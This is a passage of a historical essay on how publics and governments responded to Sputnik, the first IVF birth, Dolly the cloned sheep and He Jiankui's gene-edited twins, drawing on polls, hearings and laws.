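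Officials had also warned Eisenhower about the likely reaction. A National Security Council paper of May 1955 said that the first country to launch a satellite would gain considerable prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, then an Eisenhower assistant, called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Eisenhower approved a satellite but did not treat the project as a race. His administration chose the navy's Vanguard rocket, which was unclassified and promised better instruments, over an army proposal that could have been ready a year earlier. Keeping the satellite separate from military missiles would protect both programmes and help establish that satellites may pass over any country, a principle future spy satellites would need.

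The US Army nearly beat the Soviets. In September 1956 one of its Jupiter-C rockets reached an altitude of 682 miles, high enough to launch a satellite. Wernher von Braun, the German engineer who led the team, had instructions not to put one on board.

### Why it was still a shock

Little of this had reached the public. Six months before the launch, researchers at the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center found that about half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. Congress knew little more. Representative William Minshall of Ohio accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch", but Ryan and Keeley think he was almost certainly not among the few members the agency had briefed. American Heritage's *The Horror of Sputnik* (2007) quotes a historian's remark that Sputnik was astonishing "only for the uninformed", a group that included much of Congress and the press.

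People who did follow the subject had assumed that the United States would launch the first satellite. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, blames the government for publicising Vanguard with great confidence while doing nothing to prepare anyone for coming second. Sputnik's weight of 184 pounds surprised even specialists; the first Vanguard satellite was to weigh about three and a half. A rocket that could lift so much could presumably also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. When TASS reported a Soviet missile test in August, the CIA's deputy director had told a congressional subcommittee that the agency could neither confirm nor deny it, but Sputnik made the claim look true.

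The rocket's size partly reflected Soviet technical weakness. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space* (2024), a chapter in a book on Eisenhower's presidency, Soviet engineers needed powerful rockets because they could not yet make small instruments or light alloys. Soviet warheads were still too big for the missile's nose cone, and Soviet guidance systems were poor. Eisenhower and his advisers did not yet know this in October 1957.

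### Did Americans panic?

Polls show that Americans were much calmer about Sputnik than the familiar accounts suggest. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, for example, calls "hysteria" the only appropriate word for the mood on 5 October, and the Eisenhower Library describes a great deal of fear.

A year later, the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed polls about Sputnik at a seminar in Washington. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) summarises his review. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 46% of its sample thought the United States was at least level with Russia, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 13% thought it had fallen dangerously behind. Gallup found that only about half of people were surprised, and half of its sample from Washington and Chicago saw a blow to American prestige. In Minnesota,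 65% believed that the United States could put up its own satellite within 30 days, which was far too optimistic. In Sheboygan, Wisconsin, most people responded to a reporter with a grin and a joke.

Michael concluded that if there was any trauma, it "occurred in Washington and not among the general public". Politicians had taken the amount of news coverage as a measure of public alarm. Raymond Bauer, another social psychologist at the seminar, described a similar problem in the debates over trade. Polls showed majorities for the government's trade agreements programme, yet 90% of letters to Congress about it favoured protection.

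A survey by the pollster Claude Robinson supports this. It found that 95% of Americans knew of Sputnik and 40% had dismissed it without serious thought. When Robinson asked why the United States was behind in missiles, 69% blamed science education and 67% blamed national complacency, while 39% said Eisenhower had failed to lead. Robinson had founded the Opinion Research Corporation, so these results may overlap with the firm's figures above. Eisenhower's approval did fall, from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but Robinson dated the drop to the summer, before the launch. The country was also facing a crisis over school integration in Little Rock, Arkansas, and a weak economy.

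Some of the calm came from not understanding the event. The share of Americans who had never heard of satellites fell from 54% before the launch to under 10% within a month. But in a Baltimore survey, only about 17% had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and weeks of articles barely changed that. More than half of the people in Baltimore could not say how the Russians had done it. Someone who did not connect the satellite with missiles had little reason to be afraid. The journalist Samuel Lubell also thought that people in New Jersey had misgivings despite their apparent unconcern.

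The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic and that "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists, created the crisis. The polls support this, though they also show a good deal of moderate worry. In the 1946 interviews about the atomic bomb, people had likewise been aware of the danger and busy with other things.

### Opinion abroad

American prestige suffered more in other countries. On 17 October 1957 the United States Information Agency, which handled the government's publicity overseas, sent the White House a first assessment. According to NASA's summary, the agency found that allies were worried about a shift in the military balance, that Soviet propaganda had become much more credible, and that American prestige had taken a severe blow. It also found that near-hysteria in the United States was making friendly countries more anxious.

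Gallup found that American prestige had fallen in six of the seven foreign cities it surveyed, according to The Globalist's *America and Sputnik* (2004). Within weeks, fewer people in West Germany, France and Italy wanted to side with the United States. Radio Cairo said that the planetary era "rings the death knell of colonialism". In the Philippines, one restaurant served a Sputnik sandwich. The damage did not keep growing, and a July 1959 review of foreign opinion, which NASA reproduces, found that Western Europeans were still confident of America's general lead in technology, though they thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space.

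The most contentious question about the legitimacy of satellites was whether one country could fly them over another. No government protested when Sputnik crossed its territory, which largely settled the question. Four days after the launch, the deputy secretary of defence, Donald Quarles, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of passage in space.

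### Editors, senators and rival services

Coverage was uneven at first. *The New York Times* gave the launch a three-line headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three. Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space* finds that within 48 hours newspapers were presenting the satellite as evidence of Soviet superiority in missiles. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* describes a slower build-up over several days, as opinion-makers worked out what the launch meant for national security.

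Robert Hotz, the editor of the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, kept the story in the news. On 21 October his magazine revealed that American radar stations in Turkey had been tracking Soviet missile tests for two years. Hotz was furious that the government had told the public nothing. The disclosure made the charge against Eisenhower worse, because his administration could no longer claim it had not known about Soviet progress.

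Democratic senators had a political interest in an investigation. Stuart Symington, who had long argued that the country was falling behind in missiles, blamed Eisenhower's budgets and called for hearings, but Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, started an inquiry first. His aide George Reedy told an oral history workshop, published as NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), that he had ignored the subject for about two weeks. Then Charles Brewton, a former Senate aide, drove him into the Texas hills and told him that space could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Reedy wrote Johnson a long memorandum on 17 October. Another aide, Glen Wilson, however, remembered Johnson planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. The hearings opened on 25 November, and over six weeks they heard 73 witnesses and produced more than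 1,300 pages of testimony, according to NASA's *60 years ago*.

Even senators who had been well informed sounded alarmed. Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, told a journalist that the CIA had kept senior members fully up to date on Soviet rockets. In public he said the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon".

The armed services had their own reasons to speak up. On the day of the launch, von Braun was showing the incoming secretary of defence, Neil McElroy, around the army's rocket base in Alabama. He promised McElroy a satellite in sixty days if the government let the army try. The general in charge of the air force's nuclear bombers warned that the Soviets would attack once they had enough missiles. A navy captain said that Soviet missiles threatened every American and allied base in Western Europe. He added that the United States had countermeasures, such as bombers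 flown from aircraft carriers, but not every news outlet reported this. The physicist Edward Teller, who wanted many more nuclear weapons, called Sputnik a defeat worse than Pearl Harbor, according to *Sputnik Moments* (Wang, 2015).

The uproar also encouraged the Soviets. Premier Nikita Khrushchev's son later said that his father had at first considered Sputnik a "scientific amusement". Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007) reports that the outcry in the American press persuaded Soviet leaders to go ahead with a second satellite. Sputnik 2 went up on 3 November. It weighed 1,121 pounds and carried a dog, Laika.

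Eisenhower had promised that an American satellite would be launched in December. On 6 December, with reporters watching, the Vanguard rocket rose a few feet and exploded, and newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". Lehman thinks this was when the story changed from America catching up to America falling further behind. The army, finally given its chance, put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, 84 days after the order reached von Braun's base. Eight of the eleven Vanguard launches up to September 1959 failed.

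### What the government did

Most of the American response had backers before October 1957, and several measures needed only money or permission.

| Date | Step | What existed before Sputnik |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1957 | Eisenhower appoints a science adviser, James Killian, and creates a single director for guided missiles | A committee of scientists outside the White House; complaints about rivalry between services |
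| Around January 1958 | The Pentagon speeds up Polaris, a missile fired from submarines | Polaris was in development |
| February 1958 | The Pentagon creates the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and puts military space work under it | Separate army, navy and air force projects |
| 29 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency | An aeronautics committee founded in 1915 |
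| 2 September 1958 | Eisenhower signs the National Defense Education Act, which he had proposed as a four-year, $1.6 billion programme | A plan to support maths and science teaching |

Education is the clearest case of an existing plan that gained support after Sputnik. Eisenhower's earlier bills to build classrooms had run into fights over desegregation. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that the two of them had decided before Sputnik to try maths and science teaching instead. After the launch, almost every member of Congress wanted to help the country catch up. The main dispute was over 10,000 federal scholarships a year, which the House replaced with a loan fund. Eisenhower had never much liked the scholarships and did not mind the change.

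ARPA also suited Eisenhower, who thought competition between the armed services wasted money. According to Wang, Eisenhower used the crisis to centralise military research and then to push through a wider reorganisation of the Pentagon in 1958.

NASA was different because Eisenhower initially opposed it. He wanted space work to stay in the Defense Department and saw no point in lunar probes, telling Republican leaders in February 1958, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" But senators were proposing their own agencies, and Killian's committee argued that military control would hamper science. Eisenhower sent Congress a bill on 2 April. In July he accepted a Space Council that Johnson insisted on, and both houses passed the final version unanimously. Reedy, who worked for Johnson, counted it among only three or four major laws of the century that began in Congress. White House scientists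 did much of the design, but the pressure to create the agency certainly came from the Senate.

Defence spending rose by about $2 billion. Much of the pressure for the increase came from the Gaither Committee, which Eisenhower had appointed in April 1957 to assess a $40 billion plan for bomb shelters. Its report, which the National Security Council discussed on 7 November, went well beyond that brief. It recommended spending an extra $3–5 billion a year for five years and increasing the planned number of ICBMs from 80 to 600. Annual spending on missiles had already risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

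Congress created NASA less than ten months after Sputnik's launch, faster than it had passed the Atomic Energy Act after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had shown that it was ahead, and American politicians argued about how quickly to catch up. None of their measures restrained the technology, and the first treaty on the use of outer space came only in 1967.

### Why Eisenhower's calm failed

Eisenhower had better information than his critics. Since 1956, American U-2 aircraft had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet. He learned from the pictures that the Soviets were at most a few months ahead on ICBMs, were still testing them, and had made no preparations to deploy them. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, advised him to tell the public about the flights. Eisenhower refused because that would have endangered the programme. He wrote to a friend that there were things he could not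 mention which "would do much to allay the fears of our own people".

Eisenhower had to ask for trust without showing his evidence, and he did it badly. At a press conference on 9 October, he told 245 reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota" and called it "one small ball in the air". He also said that scientists were astonished by its weight, that the Soviets had probably gained a psychological advantage, and that he wished the United States were further ahead in missiles. Reporters could therefore quote him as either reassuring or worried. His officials kept repeating that there had never been a race, which sounded like an excuse for losing one. They also said that America's existing nuclear forces could offset any Soviet advance. Lehman argues that this made the danger seem greater and invited questions about the government's competence.

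Ordinary secrecy made this worse. Crowds at Cape Canaveral could watch American missile tests, but the government would not say which tests had worked. Clifford Furnas, a former assistant secretary of defence, told a House subcommittee that more openness would have given Americans more confidence. The Pentagon began releasing some test results within weeks of Sputnik. This openness became awkward in December, when the press watched a Vanguard rocket explode.

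Revealing the U-2 would probably not have ended the argument. The flights covered only strips of a very large country, and the CIA considered its coverage of missile sites incomplete. Eisenhower's critics could also have accepted every photograph and still asked why the United States had let the Soviets reach orbit first.

### The missile gap

In December 1957 *The Washington Post* published a summary of the secret Gaither Report and a story describing the United States as "in the gravest danger in its history". The report had warned that by 1959 a Soviet missile attack might catch American bombers almost defenceless on the ground. The committee had based its estimates on assumptions about what the Soviets had already built. On 28 December Killian told Eisenhower privately that American progress on missiles was impressive, and that the country was probably behind only because it had started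 much later.

The belief that the Soviet Union had opened a large and dangerous "missile gap" lasted for years. It was a central issue in the 1960 presidential election, and Lehman thinks it may have helped John F. Kennedy win. By 1963 officials were asking what had happened to the gap. According to American Heritage, there had been a gap, but the United States was ahead. The Soviets deployed only four R-7s as ICBMs, because the rocket took too long to prepare and was easy to destroy on the ground.

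The belief survived partly because nobody could disprove it in public. Khrushchev encouraged it, and Democrats, missile builders and parts of the armed services all stood to gain from it. Honest disagreement also played a part. A 1981 study traced the debate to intelligence analysts' uncertainty about what the Soviets were deploying, which spilled over into politics. Sputnik was one of several causes of the growth in the American nuclear stockpile, from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967.

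### "Sputnik moment"

Americans soon divided recent history into "pre-Sputnik" and "post-Sputnik". The phrase "Sputnik moment", meaning a shock that shows a country it has fallen behind and stirs it to act, became common in politics much later. Live Science's *What Exactly Is a 'Sputnik Moment'?* reports that Energy Secretary Steven Chu warned in November 2010 that China was moving to capture the lead in clean energy, and that Senator John Kerry and President Barack Obama used the phrase around the same time. In his State of the Union address of January 2011, Obama said, "This is our generation's Sputnik moment." In 2025, commentators applied the phrase to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model.

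Obama used the phrase "Sputnik moment" to seek the kind of political support for research that existed in 1958, although no rival had just launched anything. He asked for research investment on a scale not seen since the space race, but The Nation's *The 'Sputnik Moment' That Wasn't* pointed out that he was also proposing to freeze spending for five years.

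## The first IVF baby, 1978, and Dolly the cloned sheep, 1997

Governments built the atomic bomb and launched Sputnik, but small groups of researchers were behind the next two cases. In July 1978 Lesley Brown gave birth in Oldham, near Manchester, to Louise, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which egg and sperm meet in a laboratory dish. In February 1997 the world learned of Dolly, a seven-month-old Scottish sheep cloned from an adult ewe. Critics expected both techniques to have terrible consequences. IVF became ordinary medicine, while many countries have made human cloning a crime.

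### What Steptoe and Edwards did

Robert Edwards, a Cambridge physiologist, came to IVF through genetics, because he wanted to know how chromosomal disorders such as Down syndrome begin. According to Johnson's *Robert Edwards* (2011), infertility became a priority for him only after he met Patrick Steptoe, an Oldham gynaecologist, in 1968. Sperm must go through a final change before they can fertilise an egg, and this normally happens inside the woman. Barry Bavister, a graduate student, found that a more alkaline fluid helped hamster sperm fertilise eggs in a dish. Edwards, Bavister and Steptoe tried this with human eggs and published the results in *Nature* in 1969. Of 56 eggs, 18 showed signs of fertilisation, and only two of those had the two nuclei expected in a normally fertilised egg.

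Steptoe was a pioneer of laparoscopy, surgery through a small cut with a thin viewing tube, and could use it to collect ripe eggs from the ovary. The plan was to fertilise an egg, grow the embryo for a few days and place it in the womb, bypassing the woman's blocked fallopian tubes. It took years to work. At least 282 infertile women volunteered, according to *The ghostwriter and the test-tube baby* (Hopwood, 2025). By early 1979 Steptoe and Edwards had reported 32 attempts to transfer an embryo, which led to four pregnancies and two births.

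The IVF research was done in public view. Reporters crowded the stairs of Edwards's laboratory in 1969, and he kept talking to them because he thought the public should discuss the work. Only its success was a surprise in 1978, since critics had known about the research for nine years and had time to object.

### Refusal and objections

In February 1971 Edwards and Steptoe applied to Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) for long-term funding. They proposed to treat infertility and to test embryos for inherited disease, as *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* describes. The council had offered them posts and hospital beds at its new research centre in London, but Edwards preferred to stay in Cambridge and compete for a grant.

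The Medical Research Council refused to support Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on IVF. *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010), based on the council's archives, finds that referees feared abnormal babies and wanted experiments on primates first. They also thought overpopulation was a much more pressing problem than infertility. They did not regard IVF as a possible treatment, so they judged it as an experiment on healthy women, which had to meet a higher standard of safety. They also disliked the pair's appearances in the press. Only one referee raised the moral status of the embryo, according to the Progress Educational Trust's summary of the research. Edwards and Steptoe continued with private money, and Edwards spent seven years making the twelve-hour round trip to Oldham.

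Other critics were blunter. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, said the work would require people to accept infanticide, because "there are going to be a lot of mistakes". Leon Kass, a biologist and bioethicist, also predicted deformed children. Paul Ramsey, a professor of religion at Princeton, opposed IVF in a medical journal in 1972 and later told a federal board that the United States should never allow it (*On In Vitro Fertilization*, republished in 2021). In New York in 1973, a head of obstetrics removed Doris and John Del Zio's embryo from an incubator to stop a colleague's attempt at IVF. The couple sued, and their case reached court in the summer of 1978, while the Browns were expecting their baby.

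### The reveal in July 1978

Steptoe and Edwards did not control when the story came out. The *New York Post* reported the pregnancy, and British papers followed on 20 April, according to *'The men who made the breakthrough'* (Dow, 2017). With reporters besieging the hospital, Steptoe arranged an auction for exclusive access to the parents, the Browns, which the *Daily Mail* won. Rival papers put the price at £325,000, but the Browns initially received £60,000. Louise was born on 25 July, and the doctors held a press conference the next morning. A short note in *The Lancet* three weeks later gave scientists few details, and the full papers appeared only in September 1980, months after Steptoe and Edwards had published their autobiography.

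Everyone involved knew how much depended on the baby's health. Long (2026) reports in *A Baby Named Louise* that the newspaper would pay in full only if she was not "significantly malformed or mentally retarded". Before the embryo transfer, the Browns had agreed in writing to a test during pregnancy and to an abortion if it found anything abnormal. Doctors ran more than 60 tests on Louise in her first days, and a television documentary showed her naked to prove that nobody was hiding a defect.

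In 1978, British newspapers mostly wrote about the first IVF baby's parents, a shy woman and a lorry driver who had been trying for a child for years. Dow (2018) read more than 140 articles from that year for *'Now She's Just an Ordinary Baby'* and found little about embryos or unconventional families. She argues that this coverage helped make IVF seem normal.

### The polls of August 1978

Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults on 4–7 August, less than two weeks after the birth. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 93% had heard of it, 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it, while 53% said they would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. The question included a reason to oppose IVF, that it was "not natural", and a reason to favour it, that it gave childless couples a chance. Mentioning this benefit probably raised support somewhat.

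A Harris poll of 1,501 American women the same month, summarised in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), found more mixed views. 85% thought IVF should be an option for couples who could not otherwise have children, but 63% wanted to ban it as standard practice until research had shown whether it caused birth defects. Half opposed federal funding of that research. Asked what they would choose if they could not have children, 57% said adoption and 21% said IVF.

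### Twelve years to a British law

The MRC began to support IVF research in 1979, after two healthy births. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. It recommended a licensing authority for clinics and laboratories, and a limit of 14 days on growing human embryos for research. In 1985 a private member's bill to ban embryo research won a large majority at its first vote in the Commons, then ran out of time. Scientists and doctors, worried that it had nearly passed, set up a voluntary licensing body and campaigned for research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act passed in November 1990, twelve years after the first IVF birth, and made it a crime to create embryos outside the body without a licence, or to keep them beyond 14 days.

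By then there were thousands of IVF children, and few people in Parliament were trying to stop clinics from treating infertile couples. The contentious issue was embryo research, which the press had largely ignored in 1978.

In the United States, the federal bar on new IVF grants dated from August 1975, three years before Louise Brown's birth, according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare could fund such research only after an Ethics Advisory Board had considered it. In May 1978, the board agreed to review its first application. After Brown's birth, the department asked the board to consider IVF in general. The board held eleven public hearings, received over 2,000 letters and other submissions, and concluded in May 1979 that the research was ethically acceptable.

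No money followed, and a year later the health secretary, Patricia Harris, had still not decided whether to provide any. The board's staff director guessed that the decision would depend on budgets, Feld reported in *In Vitro Fertilization a Luxury*. The government then let the board lapse, and since the rules still required its advice, nobody could approve a grant. *Past Commissions*, an official history of such bodies, describes the result as a 15-year moratorium on federally supported embryo research. Private clinics were free to carry on, and the first American IVF baby was born in December 1981. Congress passed a law in 1992 on how clinics report their success rates, but it has never created a licensing system like Britain's.

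### Dolly

An ordinary lamb gets half its genes from each parent, but Dolly got nearly all her DNA from one adult ewe. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute cloned her by nuclear transfer. They took an unfertilised sheep's egg and removed its nucleus, which holds nearly all the DNA. They put the egg next to a cell from the udder of a six-year-old ewe and used pulses of electricity to fuse the two and start the egg dividing. Another sheep carried the embryo to term. Dolly was the only lamb born from the 277 eggs the team fused in this way.

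Researchers had cloned frogs decades earlier, and in 1996 the Roslin team had announced two lambs cloned from embryo cells, which attracted much less attention than Dolly later did. Many biologists doubted that a cell from an adult mammal could start again as an embryo. The team wanted a better way to produce genetically modified livestock, as Sinclair (2021) explains in *Dolly at 25… is she '… still goin' strong?'*, and was not trying to copy people.

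Dolly was born on 5 July 1996, and her makers said nothing in public while they prepared a paper for *Nature*. *The Observer* broke the story on 23 February 1997, four days before the paper came out. Newspapers almost immediately shifted their attention to human cloning. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* put ranks of identical Hitlers, Einsteins and Claudia Schiffers on its cover.

Gallup began its yearly question on the morality of cloning only in May 2001, so its results don't measure the first reaction to Dolly in 1997. In 2001, 88% of Americans called cloning humans morally wrong and 7% called it acceptable, while 63% said cloning animals, as had been done with Dolly, was wrong. In January 2003, days after a company linked to a religious sect claimed without evidence to have cloned a baby, 86% said cloning designed to produce a human birth should be illegal.

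### Rules within days

On 24 February, the day after the *Observer* story, President Bill Clinton gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report on cloning. On 4 March, nine days after the story, his *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* barred federal money for cloning human beings (Clinton, 1997). Earlier limits on embryo research already barred much of this funding, but Seachrist reported that they did not explicitly cover embryos meant for implantation and did not bind every agency. Clinton also asked private laboratories to refrain voluntarily from cloning human beings. Harold Varmus, the director of the National Institutes of Health, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*, that the order would reassure the public and give the commission "time to think things through".

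The commission reported in June, slightly late. It said that any attempt to create a child by nuclear transfer was morally unacceptable for the time being, mainly because the technique was unsafe. It recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it.

Britain already had a regulator, the authority created by the 1990 Act. It soon declared that cloning needed a licence and that it would not issue one for treatment, as *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* recounts. The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed cloning, argued in court that the Act did not cover it, because the Act defined an embryo by fertilisation and a cloned egg is never fertilised. The High Court agreed in November 2001. Within three weeks Parliament closed the gap by making it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, and higher courts later overturned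 the ruling.

International bodies also responded quickly by their own standards. In November 1997 UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific body, adopted a declaration calling reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity. The Council of Europe, which had a bioethics convention almost ready when Dolly appeared, opened a protocol against cloning human beings for signature in January 1998, though it binds only the countries that ratify it. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, but governments could not agree whether it should also forbid cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a declaration with no legal force, by 84 votes to 34.

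Congress stalled on the same question. BioCentury's *Drawing the line at humans* (1997) reported that, within days of the disclosure, Senator Kit Bond introduced a bill to ban federal funding for human cloning. Then Richard Seed, a physicist who had appeared at the Ethics Advisory Board's hearing on IVF in Boston nearly twenty years earlier, announced that he would clone people. In February 1998, senators tried to rush through a general ban, which failed after patient groups and scientists objected that it would also stop medical research. The House passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, though some states do.

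### Why people accepted IVF and not human cloning

Louise Brown's good health clearly influenced the MRC, which changed an eight-year policy on the evidence of two babies. Its effect on the public is less certain. Americans approved of IVF within two weeks, when one healthy newborn was very little evidence of safety, and most women still wanted more tests. Dolly also looked healthy, and people could see her on television, but that did not persuade them to accept cloning even for animals. A healthy sheep was unlikely to reassure people about cloning children, and nobody has produced a cloned child whose health might.

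Patient demand explains more of the difference. About one British family in ten was thought to be childless in 1978, according to *The beginning of becoming a human*, and many more people could imagine being in the Browns' position. Infertile couples wrote to Edwards throughout the 1970s, and witnesses told the Ethics Advisory Board that the government should pay for "therapeutic conception". This demand already existed in 1971, when the MRC's referees gave it little weight, but the birth made it visible to people who had not noticed it before.

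IVF in 1978 gave infertile couples something they wanted, but human cloning had almost no such patients. In 1997 people saw a cloned sheep and judged human cloning, a use that its makers had not proposed. The technique alone cannot explain the hostility, because opinion was different when the question mentioned a medical benefit. In another Gallup survey, 59% of Americans favoured cloning human organs or body parts for transplants, and only 8% favoured cloning designed to produce a human being.

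IVF and cloning may also differ morally in a way that has little to do with demand. IVF produces a new combination of two people's genes, while cloning copies someone who already exists. *Is cloning horses ethical?* notes that many writers find this an affront to human dignity but do not define the phrase very well. Polls cannot easily separate this objection from the lack of patients, because human cloning has faced both from the start.

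Why governments acted so fast in 1997 needs a separate explanation, and the decisive factor seems to be how little a ban disrupted. No federal project was trying to clone humans, as Palca (1997) pointed out in *Clinton And Cloning* when Clinton announced his order, so the order took nothing away from anyone. The same politicians, with the same public behind them, could not pass a law once it threatened research that scientists and patients wanted, and the UN failed at the same point. Britain's regulator could also ban cloning with little disruption, partly because Parliament had spent the 1980s on the harder argument over embryos.

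People disagree about whether IVF shows that early fears fade. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* says it does, but also notes that the alarm in the American media did not match public opinion. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* objects that people welcomed IVF from the beginning, so it is no precedent for technologies they reject. The polls mostly support the second view. According to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, Australians' approval of IVF for infertile married couples was already 77% in 1981 and rose to 86% by 2001. Doctors and funders changed their minds most. Edwards won a Nobel Prize in 2010, and He Jiankui later hoped to follow the same path. Human cloning has not gained similar acceptance. In May 2026, 86% of Americans told Gallup it was morally wrong, down from 88% in 2001.

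## He Jiankui's gene-edited babies, 2018

He Jiankui was a biophysicist in his early thirties at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. In a 2017 ethics statement, his team predicted that its work "will surpass" IVF, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018). In October 2018 a woman in his trial gave birth to twin girls, whom he called Lulu and Nana, the first children born from gene-edited embryos. Fourteen months later a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison.

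### The experiment

CRISPR is a gene-editing tool adapted from a bacterial immune system. A guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts both strands. When the cell repairs the cut, it often adds or loses a few letters, which can disable a gene. He Jiankui targeted CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. Some Europeans inherit a broken version, and people with two broken copies are highly resistant to the virus. People whose genes were edited when they were embryos can pass the change on to their children, so scientists had argued much more about editing embryos than about editing a patient's blood cells.

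Xinhua reported the Guangdong provincial investigators' findings in *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019). The project began in June 2016, and the experiments ran from March 2017 to November 2018 under a fake ethics certificate. Eight couples joined, each with an HIV-positive man and an HIV-negative woman. One couple dropped out, five did not conceive, and two women became pregnant. The second pregnancy produced a third edited child in 2019.

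The team told couples that the technique might produce a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS". It also paid each couple 280,000 yuan (about $40,000) to keep the trial confidential, according to the bioethicists Ruipeng Lei and Renzong Qiu in The Hastings Center's *Chinese Bioethicists*. Lei and Qiu think the payment and the lack of disclosure invalidated the couples' consent.

### Unsafe and unnecessary

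The children did not need the edit to be born without HIV. Clinics can wash the virus out of sperm before fertilisation, and the trial did this. The edit could only protect the children from catching HIV later in life, which most people can avoid in easier ways, as two Chinese gene-editing researchers, Wang and Yang (2019), pointed out in *Gene-edited babies*.

The couples may have seen the trial differently, since it may have been the only way for some of them to get fertility treatment in China. The country barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, and the team got around the rule by sending other people to take the men's blood tests. He Jiankui had also looked for couples who had suffered from the stigma of HIV and wanted to spare their children from it.

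Wang and Yang assumed that the data He Jiankui presented were true and still found serious problems. Neither girl has the natural European mutation, a deletion of 32 DNA letters. Nana has two altered copies of CCR5, with changes that nobody had studied in people. Lulu has one normal copy and one that lacks 15 letters, and He Jiankui acknowledged that she would not be protected from HIV. Even people with two copies of the natural mutation can catch some strains of the virus. CCR5 also has a normal role in immunity, and mice without it are more vulnerable to several other infections.

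The team checked embryos by reading the DNA of a few cells before choosing which to implant. The test could not rule out mosaicism, in which different cells in one body carry different edits, because the untested cells might not match. It was also poor at finding accidental cuts elsewhere in the genome, since copying the DNA of a single cell introduces errors. Of 19 embryos tested this way, 12 still had unedited copies of the gene.

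### The people who knew

About sixty people outside the trial knew or suspected what was happening, according to a list kept by Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's American public relations specialist. Ferrell called them the "circle of trust", and Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) traced many of them.

Scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans reacted in different ways. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's DNA-sequencing company, wrote that the edit met no real medical need and risked the child's health. When he heard of the pregnancy in April 2018, he replied that he was pleased for He Jiankui but would "rather not be kept in the loop". He stayed on as an adviser to the company, as Choi and Marchione (2019) reported in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*. Stephen Quake, who had supervised He Jiankui at Stanford,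 said he had advised against the experiment, but he answered the same news with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" In January 2018 Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, angrily told He Jiankui for at least half an hour why he should not do it. Porteus left believing he had talked him out of it, but the team had already tried to start one pregnancy.

Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, was more closely involved. He sat in on a consent meeting in June 2017. STAT later reported that he had regularly received data on the trial's participants, as Williams notes in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*. Deem denies this through his lawyers.

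None of these scientists raised a public alarm. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that some said afterwards they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. That is believable of Porteus, who heard about a plan, but less so of people who had received an email about a pregnancy. By then, though, reporting it could no longer have prevented the editing.

It is less clear what Chinese officials knew. He Jiankui wrote that he had discussed the date of the announcement with a "Mayor Xie", whom two of his associates identified as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. The Harvard geneticist George Church guessed that the government must have known everything, because China has such good surveillance. The Guangdong investigators said that He Jiankui had deliberately dodged supervision, but they published no documents to support their account.

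### A publicity campaign overtaken

Ferrell planned the announcement for a month or two after the Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing, which would open in Hong Kong on 27 November 2018. A scientific paper and an exclusive Associated Press story would appear together. He Jiankui had also commissioned a poll of Chinese opinion on gene editing, and the team was recording videos for YouTube.

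Then, without telling Ferrell, He Jiankui posted a description of the trial on an official Chinese registry. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* found it, and early on 26 November, Chinese time, the magazine reported that a team in Shenzhen was trying to create gene-edited babies, though it did not know whether any had been born. He Jiankui then let the Associated Press publish its account of the twins, and he and Ferrell released five unfinished videos. The press therefore disclosed the work first, and He Jiankui explained it himself within hours.

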